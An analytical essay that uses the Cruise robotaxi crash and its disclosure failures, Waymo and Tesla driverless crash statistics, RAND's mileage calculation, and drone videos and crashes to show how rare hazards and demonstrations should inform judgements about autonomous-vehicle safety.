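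A car that ignores apparent hazards can look better in a demonstration, even if nobody intends to hide a danger. Suppose a car brakes unnecessarily once every ten miles and meets a real emergency once every 100,000 miles. On a 20-mile ride, a passenger would experience two false alarms on average, but the chance of a real emergency would be 0.02%. A car that ignored both would seem at least as good on 9,998 rides out of 10,000. Incentives can have a similar effect during ordinary testing. ATG paid some staff bonuses for reaching milestones, and Uber later acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". If managers mainly want miles without human intervention, safety drivers may hesitate to take over when they should.

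### Cruise's collision in San Francisco

Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), had gone further than Uber and removed the safety driver. On the night of 2 October 2023, one of its cars was waiting, empty, at a red light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. After the light turned green, a woman stepped onto the crossing on the far side against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

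Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). The robotaxi had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. It accelerated while she crossed its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the lane before the robotaxi reached her. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility.

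The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Within a second, the robotaxi's software stopped tracking her, though it still detected her intermittently, and the car then sped up slightly. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact. According to Exponent, braking at that moment would have prevented the robotaxi from hitting her, but the car did not send a braking command for another half second and hit her at 18.6 mph.

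The robotaxi stopped with the woman underneath it. Its software had misidentified the collision as a side impact, so about a twentieth of a second later the car set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The car's left-side camera captured her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify them. The car was already in the lane next to the curb, but a location error kept the software from recognising this, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

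Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have happened if not for the Nissan's driver. Koopman calls this narrowly true but incomplete, since robotaxis have to cope with other people's mistakes. Quinn Emanuel's argument is least persuasive about the dragging, since Exponent acknowledged that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

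Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early and that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging. He is probably right about the dragging, because even the remote operators who connected to the car could hear the bumps. He also thinks a safety driver might have kept the robotaxi from hitting the pedestrian at all. That is less certain, because the safety driver in the Uber crash in Tempe was looking at her phone.

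### The video that Cruise played to regulators

Cruise's remote operators, contractors in Arizona, connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still dragging the woman. By the time the company briefed officials the next day, more than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging. But some of the staff giving the briefings learned of it only "on the fly" while watching the video with officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

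That video was 45 seconds long and had nine panes. Staff debated whether to play all of it and decided to, for fear of being "accused of hiding the ball", Insurance Journal reported in *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning to Roads* (2024). They hoped it would "speak for itself", according to Gizmodo. But a poor internet connection made it freeze and black out, and Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's employees then "remained silent". The video did not play at all in the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. The California DMV said it learned about the dragging later, from another agency. San Francisco officials saw the full video without connection problems and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

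According to Cruise, Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors, reviewed more than 200,000 documents, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive regulators in those briefings. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in comments on the report that the law firm's clients include both Cruise and GM. Smith (2024) also found that the report contains almost nothing about GM's part in events. Koopman advises readers to assume that both investigations present Cruise as favourably as possible.

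Even on that favourable reading, the internet connection explains only part of the failure. Cruise could have told the regulators in one sentence that the car had dragged a woman 20 feet. It also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash. A paralegal drafted the first report with little oversight, but the deputy general counsel and the communications director had approved a draft narrative that omitted the dragging. Journalists saw a version of the video that ended at impact.

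On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company soon took its cars off the road nationwide. GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of its almost 4,000 employees, Fortune (2024) reported. Cruise later confirmed that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating it, according to IoT World Today. Cruise paid the injured woman more than $8 million, according to a news report cited in Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). Koopman writes that the poor disclosure, more than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down operations. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger write in *Rise of the machines* (2026) that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down self-driving programmes, although they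 may not represent self-driving vehicles' broader crash record.

### Why it is slow to fix rare hazards one at a time

Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case" when he justified keeping the fleet on the road. Staff described the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an accident as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". This exact sequence may well be extremely rare, but a fleet's safety depends on how often it encounters rare events of any kind.

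Suppose there are 1,000 different hazards that a car can't handle, and it meets each one once every 10 million miles on average. Any one of them would seem negligible, but together they produce an encounter every 10,000 miles. If engineers fix 100 of them, they remove only a tenth of the danger, and the car still meets one of the remaining 900 about every 11,100 miles.

The remaining hazards also get harder to find. If hazards appear independently and at random, a test fleet is expected to have met 1,000 × (1 − e^(−D/10,000,000)) of them at least once after D miles. The table assumes that engineers fix each hazard perfectly as soon as a car meets it.

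| Test miles | Hazards fixed, on average | Miles between encounters with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1.05 million | 100 | 11,100 |
| 6.9 million | 500 | 20,000 |
| 23 million | 900 | 100,000 |
| 46 million | 990 | 1 million |

These numbers are illustrative. Real hazards vary in frequency, and not every encounter ends in a crash. This variation can make early progress misleading. Suppose the car also has ten common hazards, each of which it meets once in 10,000 miles. It then meets a hazard every 909 miles on average. Engineers will find the ten common hazards quickly, and fixing them raises the distance to 10,000 miles, an elevenfold improvement. The 1,000 rare hazards remain, and fixing the next hundred raises the distance by only 11%. A company that extrapolated from its early progress would badly underestimate the remaining work.

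A demonstration is even less informative about rare hazards. If 1,000 of them remain unresolved, a 20-mile demonstration drive has only a 0.2% chance of encountering one. The number of miles a company needs to measure safety directly depends on the kind of harm.

Cruise's recall addressed only part of the problem regulators were investigating. On 16 October 2023, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Cruise's vehicles were careful enough around pedestrians in the roadway. The agency closed it with a recall that covered the collision detection subsystem in 950 units of Cruise's driverless software, according to NHTSA's published recall filing. Better collision detection could stop a car from driving on after it hits someone, but it would not make the car slow down when another vehicle is about to hit a pedestrian in the next lane.

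### Whether general caution can replace separate fixes

A single rule might handle many hazards, whereas the calculation assumes that each one needs its own fix. A person who has never seen a mattress on a road will still slow down for one. A good automated system might likewise slow down for anything it can't identify, and so handle many hazards that its engineers never listed. If this rule dealt with 90% of the 1,000 hazards, the car would meet one it couldn't handle every 100,000 miles, and nobody would have to discover the 900 it could handle first.

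Both crashes give some support for this. When the Cruise car braked, its software was no longer classifying the woman reliably. It braked because something occupied the space ahead and might be a vulnerable road user. This was general caution, although it came too late. ATG's changes after the Tempe crash were also partly general. The new software kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, which should help with anything that is hard to identify, whereas the new rule about jaywalkers covers only one kind of behaviour. In ATG's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. However, ATG's engineers had already studied that crash, so the result is weak evidence about how the software would handle unfamiliar ones.

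Cruise's crash is also evidence against relying on general caution. The manoeuvre that dragged the woman was meant as a precaution, to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, but here the software had misinterpreted what had happened. Koopman suggests waiting for remote assistance after a collision instead. He also suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move away quickly. ATG faced a similar trade-off when it suppressed hard braking to avoid false alarms. A cautious car has to recognise when it doesn't understand a situation, without stopping constantly in ordinary traffic.

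An independent team could test this with hazards that the engineers have not seen. It could choose hazards at random from a large collection, recreate them in simulation or with dummies on a closed course, and include accidents that happened after the engineers finished the software. The team would count how often the car avoids harm. It would also count how often the same version brakes or stops needlessly on ordinary roads, because otherwise a car that never moved would get a perfect score.

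The engineers could then use half of the hazards to improve the software, while the team kept the other half secret for a second test. Similar improvement on both halves would be good evidence that the car had become more cautious in general, but if it improved only on the half the engineers had seen, they would still be fixing hazards one at a time. Even a good result would apply only to the kinds of hazard in the collection, so the team should not leave out accidents because they sound far-fetched. Cruise's staff, for example, might well have left out another car throwing a pedestrian into the robotaxi's lane.

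## Driverless mileage as evidence: Waymo and Tesla

A company that runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel can measure their safety directly by dividing the number of crashes by the distance driven. Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, and Tesla's had covered 3.1 million by mid-October. Whether those miles are enough to measure the rate of a particular harm depends on how rare it is.

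### The RAND calculation

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. It started from the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

Treat each mile as a separate trial in which someone dies with probability F. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)^n. To conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below F, this probability has to fall to 5%, which gives

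n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F.

Driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. This figure comes from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

More common events need fewer test miles because the number of miles required is inversely proportional to the event rate. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. For reported crashes, at 190 per 100 million miles, 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough.

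These are minimum distances, since they assume a perfect record. One death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require a fleet as deadly as human drivers to drive 8.8 billion miles, in which about 96 people would die. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises models from RAND, the carmaker Volvo and the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, because that comes from the exact formula above.

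Kalra and Paddock thought existing fleets could not drive such distances before companies released the cars to the public. Waymo (2026) reports that its fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it could drive 275 million miles in about 16 months. But the fleet carries paying passengers, so the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem because people want to know that a system is safe before a company deploys it widely, but only wide deployment can supply the data.

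Waymo's total is now close to RAND's figure, but this doesn't settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths. The figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category. RAND's death rate also covers all American roads, including motorways, and all vehicles, including motorcycles. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to detect a significant difference in deaths in the areas where it operates. It points instead to a simulation, which it ran itself, of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The results are encouraging: Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

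### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has plenty of data on less severe crashes. On its online safety hub, it compares its number of crashes with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of fault. The hub shows confidence intervals only as bars on charts, so the intervals in the table are calculated from the published counts and percentages, treating the human estimate as exact.

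| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human estimate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 64–92% |
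| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into another's rear | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36–58% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, probably because a robotaxi can do less to prevent another driver from hitting it from behind. Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an estimated 13 for human drivers, but that difference is not statistically significant.

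The count of three serious crashes could still rise, because Waymo relies on police reports for this category and marks a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the report. In an earlier edition of the hub, covering 170.7 million miles to December 2025, Waymo's figures also implied three serious crashes, so it has since added about 100 million miles without adding one. At the earlier rate, there was about a 17% chance of that, so it is not especially surprising.

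Waymo uses the methods from its peer-reviewed papers, including one by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) on its first 56.7 million driverless miles. It also publishes the underlying data so that others can check the results. Independent studies are still valuable because Waymo employees wrote much of this research.

Teoh and colleagues, at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), read descriptions of 736 crashes that self-driving companies had reported to the federal regulator NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, and decided that 22% qualified or might qualify. On this measure, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers in the same areas. The Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, and other drivers rear-ended them 40% less often. The judgements are subjective, but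 at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each.

The IIHS found a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers only in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The study ended in 2024, when Waymo had probably driven few miles there. The hub now shows 84% fewer injury crashes over 21 million miles in Austin, but it defines a crash differently, so the two results don't show how much Waymo improved.

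### How Waymo estimates human crash rates

Waymo calculates the human crash rate by dividing crashes in state police records by official estimates of the distance people drive. It includes only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and leaves out motorways because its own motorway mileage is still small.

Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for where in each county its cars drive. If 30% of Waymo's miles are in one district, that district's human crash rate makes up 30% of the benchmark. The estimated human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would make a robotaxi in San Francisco look much more dangerous than it is relative to local drivers.

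Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi company counts every crash its cars are in, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022 the national figures were 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 crashes per million miles. Using the lower figure would make a robotaxi that crashed exactly as often as human drivers look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

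NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to compensate. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the human figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which if anything understates its advantage.

The benchmark is less well matched in other ways. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for this because the human mileage data are not broken down by time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers. Waymo says it wants to measure the effect of replacing the driving that actually happens. That is a reasonable aim, but the results do not show how its cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. Empty robotaxis can also lower Waymo's injury rate because they have no occupants to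 injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy even in an empty car, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries.

### A child struck near a school

Even a well-measured average can hide a dangerous fault in one situation. A Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. According to Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*, Waymo claimed that its car had braked faster than a human driver probably would have. Even if that is true, investigators also need to know whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school.

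Such a crash is one of seven pedestrian injuries in Waymo's statistics. If a software fault near schools had injured five more children, the total would be 12, still 87% below the estimated 93 for human drivers. The overall reduction would not reassure parents at those schools, and engineers who looked only at that figure might not notice the fault.

### Tesla's crashes with monitors on board

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin at first carried safety monitors. By February 2026, the robotaxis had been in 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, Fortune (2026) reported. Fortune compared this with two rates for human drivers. Tesla's figure was one minor collision every 229,000 miles, or about four over the same distance. The other rate, which Fortune attributed to NHTSA, was one crash every 500,000 miles, or 1.6 over the same distance. By that rate, the robotaxis looked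 more than eight times as crash-prone as people.

The second comparison is unfair to Tesla. Its human rate of one crash every 500,000 miles is close to the national rate for crashes rather than for crashed vehicles. Counting crashed vehicles, human drivers would have had about 2.6 police-reported crashes over the same distance. Companies also have to report minor collisions that most people would not report to the police. After correcting for this, TechSpot gives a human rate of one crash every 200,000 miles, which would again mean about four crashes.

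If 22% of the 14 crashes were serious enough for a police report, as Teoh and colleagues found for earlier robotaxi crashes, Tesla would have had about three such crashes, roughly as many as human drivers would have had. But NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, the month Tesla launched the service, so the share was probably higher. If half of the crashes were that serious, Tesla would have had seven, and human drivers would have about a 2% chance of having at least that many.

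By March 2026, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had been in 17 crashes, all with a monitor on board, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, a seller's blog post. Two caused minor injuries, one of which required hospital treatment. The monitors may have prevented other crashes, so the count probably understates how often the software would have crashed without them.

### Tesla's 3.1 million driverless miles

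Tesla began counting miles driven without a monitor on 22 January 2026. In July its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the cars had driven more than 380,000 such miles without a "notable" incident, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. He also said that reported incidents involved others hitting stationary Teslas. Without a definition of "notable", Tesla can decide afterwards which incidents qualify.

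Tesla's October Robotaxi Safety Report is more specific. Tesla Mag reports that the cars drove 3.1 million miles by 18 October with no injuries, no airbag deployments and no strikes on pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 collisions with injuries, 4.1 with airbag deployments and 0.52 with a pedestrian or cyclist over the same distance.

If human drivers would have m such collisions on average, and collisions happen independently, the chance that they would have none is e^(−m). At 95% confidence, observing zero collisions is compatible with a rate of up to about 3/m times the human rate. For deaths, the table uses the national rate from Kalra and Paddock.

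| Outcome | Human estimate | Chance of zero at the human rate | Highest compatible rate, relative to human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury collisions | 9.1 | 0.0001 | 0.33 |
| Airbag deployments | 4.1 | 0.017 | 0.73 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist strikes | 0.52 | 0.59 | 5.8 |
| Deaths | 0.034 | 0.97 | 88 |

If Tesla's estimates are sound, the absence of injuries is strong evidence that the robotaxis cause fewer injuries than human drivers would. The airbag result is weaker but still meaningful evidence. The absence of pedestrian and cyclist strikes is almost no evidence of safety, because human drivers would probably have had none either. The record is even less informative about deaths, since a fleet could be dozens of times as deadly as human drivers and still have this record.

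The July claim was much weaker evidence than the October one, although both were claims of a clean record. At the human injury rate Tesla estimated, human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 injury collisions in 380,000 miles, with a 33% chance of having none.

The record also doesn't show that Tesla is safer than Waymo. A fleet with Waymo's Austin rate of 0.52 injury crashes per million miles would average about 1.6 injury crashes over Tesla's distance, and would have a 20% chance of having none.

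### Which injuries Tesla counts

Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact in the collision. Tesla Mag describes a case that Tesla excluded under this rule. Another vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. The rule makes sense for counting injuries that the robotaxi caused, but for a fair comparison, Tesla would have to apply it to human drivers too, because they also get hit while waiting at stop signs.

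*5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026) reports that Tesla used local police and crash-investigation data for the human estimate. Neither this article nor Tesla Mag mentions a first-contact rule for human drivers, and the size of the estimate suggests that there wasn't one. It works out to 2.9 injury collisions per million miles, close to Waymo's human benchmark of 3.25 in Austin, which counts injury crashes regardless of which vehicle struck first. But Tesla's figure also covers other cities, so the similarity doesn't prove that Tesla counted crashes the same way.

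Another possible injury has since appeared in a federal filing. In September 2026, a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and a passenger claimed to have sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. It is unclear from the published summary whether a monitor was on board. If one was, the trip would not belong in Tesla's driverless total. The passenger's claim doesn't establish an injury, but Waymo counts alleged injuries.

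Most collisions involve two vehicles, and only one makes the first contact, so the rule might roughly halve the human estimate. The table uses that assumption to compare ways of counting.

| Counting rule | Tesla injuries | Human estimate | Highest compatible rate, relative to human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact for Tesla only | 0 | 9.1 | 0.33 |
| First contact for both | 0 | 4.55 | 0.66 |
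| All collisions for both, including the SUV and the pothole | 2 | 9.1 | 0.69 |
| First contact for both, including the pothole | 1 | 4.55 | 1.04 |

In three of the four cases, the data still support the claim that Tesla's robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers do. In the fourth, they narrowly fail to support it at 95% confidence. Tesla could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing an estimate for human drivers that uses Tesla's own rule.

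### Later crash filings

By November, NHTSA's file of automated-driving crashes contained 43 Tesla robotaxi reports, up from 22 in July, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. Most describe very minor collisions. The median speed before impact was 1 mph, and none of the crashes happened on a highway. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, citing the news site Electrek, gives the highest speed as 29 mph.

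Eight reports concerned the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. Four of these crashes happened in the Austin service at 5 mph or less, without injuries. In one, a car carrying a passenger drove over a raised concrete edge, crossed a pavement and dropped off a kerb. The other four happened during tests with a human driver, and NHTSA filed them separately from the 43. Two caused minor injuries, and one was a collision at 53 mph in Philadelphia. Tesla withheld its descriptions of all four as confidential business information, so the public cannot tell what the software did. AutoGuide notes that the 3.1 million miles exclude those driven by these test cars and the monitored robotaxis.

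*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a commentator's newsletter, argues that robotaxi crashes have been increasing faster than mileage. Crash reports roughly doubled between July and November, while driverless mileage had grown about eightfold by mid-October, which seems to contradict that claim. But NHTSA's file includes crashes both with and without monitors, so dividing the total by driverless miles alone would give a meaningless rate.

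A problem can also exist before it causes a crash. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) recorded in October that the agency had begun evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos, and the agency listed no crashes or injuries. If the allegation is true, Tesla's record of no pedestrian strikes offers little reassurance, because human drivers would probably also have hit no pedestrians over the same distance.

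### Mismatched crashes and newer cars

In a May 2026 investigation, Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review how Tesla compares its supervised FSD software with human drivers. Ten called the comparison misleading marketing rather than a serious safety study. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with all crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Reuters found that this inflated Tesla's claimed safety by a factor of three. The same federal data identified crashes with airbag deployments, so Tesla could have used those for the comparison.

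On its website, Tesla argues that the tow-away data are the closest match to its own measure of major collisions, but acknowledges that differences in reporting may bias the comparison. Tesla considers it more direct to compare Teslas using FSD with manually driven Teslas. That comparison avoids many differences between vehicles, but people choose when to use FSD and supervise it, so it cannot show how safe the software would be without supervision.

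The investigation came before the robotaxi report, so its findings may not apply to that report. If the estimate of 4.1 airbag collisions were also three times too high, human drivers would have a 25% chance of having none, and Tesla's zero would be weak evidence. An overestimate that large seems unlikely, because the estimate is equivalent to 1.3 per million miles, already below Waymo's human benchmark of 2.32 for airbag crashes in Austin.

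The second problem is that Tesla compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks recent safety features. Koopman told Reuters that any new car is "dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car". This objection also applies to Waymo, whose benchmark includes vehicles of all ages.

Waymo responded with a study, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, of insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles. Compared with all human-driven vehicles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Compared only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This implies that the newer cars had roughly a fifth fewer injury claims than the average vehicle, a difference far too small to explain Waymo's record. If the human estimate in the Tesla comparison also fell by a fifth, to 7.3 injury collisions, the chance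 of human drivers having none would still be below 0.1%.

### Software updates and remote help

Both companies combine miles driven by different versions of their software. Waymo argues that it needs to combine them to have enough data, that recent miles make up a growing share, and that it evaluates each new release before deployment. Of its 271.3 million miles, 37% came from the first half of 2026. These points support using the total to judge the fleet's overall record, but a serious fault in the newest version could take time to show in it.

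Tesla's miles are more recent. Its driverless total passed one million only at the start of September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026), so its cars drove about two-thirds of the 3.1 million miles in about the next six weeks. But Tesla plans to introduce a major new version of its driving software, FSD v15, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. Tesla would need about a million miles without an injury to show from mileage alone that the new version causes fewer injuries than human drivers. That would take two weeks at its late-October pace of about half a million miles a week. To show in the same way that the new version hits fewer pedestrians and cyclists, Tesla would need about 18 million miles without hitting one.

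Tesla has reported five crashes that happened after a remote operator took control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. In one, the operator drove the car onto a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla includes crashes under remote control in its robotaxi safety statistics, which is the right way to measure the safety of the service. But it doesn't disclose how often operators take over, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the driving the software does unaided.

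Waymo says its remote staff do not drive the cars. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, it said they give advice that the software can accept or reject. Trained employees can also move a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph, though Waymo said it had used this tool only in training. Waymo also says an outside audit found its remote assistance consistent with industry best practice. As a company expands, it has to add remote staff or reduce how often its cars need help.

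### New cities

A good safety record in one city is weaker evidence about another, where the roads and drivers differ. Waymo's results in Atlanta are some evidence that its performance carries over to new cities. In its first 5.4 million miles there, Waymo reported 86% fewer injury crashes and 94% fewer airbag crashes than its human benchmark, both statistically significant differences. It also had no serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.2 over the same distance, and would have a 30% chance of having none. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, said in a comment published by Waymo that the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions.

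The reduction in injury crashes varies by city, however, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo drives only on urban roads that it has already mapped. Its results provide little evidence of how it performs in snow, which is rare in all five cities, or on motorways, which the comparison excludes.

Tesla's mileage is much more concentrated. Austin accounts for 68% of it, and former employees told Reuters that the company prepared the cars for particular streets there. The total excludes the San Francisco Bay Area because California requires a safety driver. Tesla had driven only about 160,000 driverless miles in Orlando, Tampa and Miami combined by 18 October. At the estimated human injury rate, human drivers would have about a 63% chance of covering that distance without an injury collision.

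## Drones: laboratory flights and Amazon's delivery service

Around 2012, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania released videos of small four-rotor helicopters (quadrotors) that flipped, assembled structures and flew in close formation. Many viewers did not realise that a computer was tracking every quadrotor through cameras mounted around the laboratory. According to Hizook's post on honest robot videos, the cameras cost $20,000 to $50,000. Its author had to explain to disappointed people that their $300 hobby drones could not do the same.

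The researchers did not hide the cameras, which are mentioned in the narration of the video on aggressive manoeuvres. The formation-flying video does not mention them, and the omission matters more there because the formation depended on external cameras, while a quadrotor can do a single flip without them.

### What the cameras supplied

The Penn laboratory used 20 cameras made by Vicon. In a typical motion-capture system, each camera shines infrared light into the room and records reflections from small markers on the drone. A computer uses the cameras' known positions to calculate where their lines of sight to a marker cross. It then works out the drone's position and tilt from several markers. The Vicon system could do this to within about a millimetre, up to 1,000 times a second. A computer on the ground often planned the drone's movements as well.

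A quadrotor flying at 3 metres per second moves only 3 millimetres between measurements taken 1,000 times a second, so the controller can correct an error almost immediately. Outdoors, an ordinary satellite receiver is typically wrong by a few metres. If it updates ten times a second, a drone flying at the same speed moves 30 centimetres between measurements. Quadrotors relying on such receivers could not safely hold formation half a metre apart, because the error would be larger than the gap between them. They would also have to cope with wind and with obstacles that nobody had entered into the planning computer.

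The videos were therefore good evidence that the quadrotors could follow a difficult path when a computer had their exact positions, but no evidence that they could determine their own position. Hizook's author worried that if researchers later managed the same flights with on-board sensors, the public would think it had already seen this done.

### Amazon's route to customers

A delivery drone cannot rely on a ring of cameras. In 2013, Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, announced plans for delivery drones and said they could be serving customers in about five years. Amazon made its first American demonstration delivery about four years later, according to BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building* (2026). Regular deliveries began only in 2022, in Lockeford, California, and College Station, Texas.

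Customers in the early trials had to put a marker in their backyard and name someone to watch the drone's flight path, according to *Amazon Prime Air*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. FLYING's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval* reports that the Lockeford service had completed just 100 deliveries after several months.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had allowed Amazon to fly an earlier drone, the MK27, beyond the operator's sight in 2020. FAA staff watched nine demonstration flights over two days that July, PaxEx.Aero reported. Even if all nine succeeded, the 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate would be only 72%. But the FAA also had Amazon's test data, and it required the drone to stay well away from people and buildings.

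Amazon's drones crashed at least eight times in 13 months around 2021, and one crash set a field on fire at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Amazon says it designs trials there to push the aircraft to their limits. That is a fair defence, since crashes in deliberately harsh tests are weak evidence of how often a drone would crash on an ordinary delivery. In November 2024, Amazon began customer deliveries with a new model, the MK30. It has six propellers, carries up to five pounds and drops packages from about 13 feet.

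### Two drones that shut off their motors in the air

On 16 December 2024, an MK30 was returning to its landing pad at Pendleton when it cut power to all six propellers 217 feet above the ground. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*, a Bloomberg report republished by SupplyChainBrain, attributes the shutdowns to false readings from the lidar that measured the drones' height. Because of these readings, the software registered the drones as already on the ground and shut down their motors.

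The NTSB blamed "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to the copy of its finding in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. But the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

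Amazon built the MK30 to fly in rain, according to Robotics 24/7, so if it was raining, the drones failed in conditions they were designed for. If it was dry, the update had caused a fault that could appear even in good weather. Either way, the drones crashed while Amazon was testing the update at its range, which is a much better place to discover such a fault than above a customer's house.

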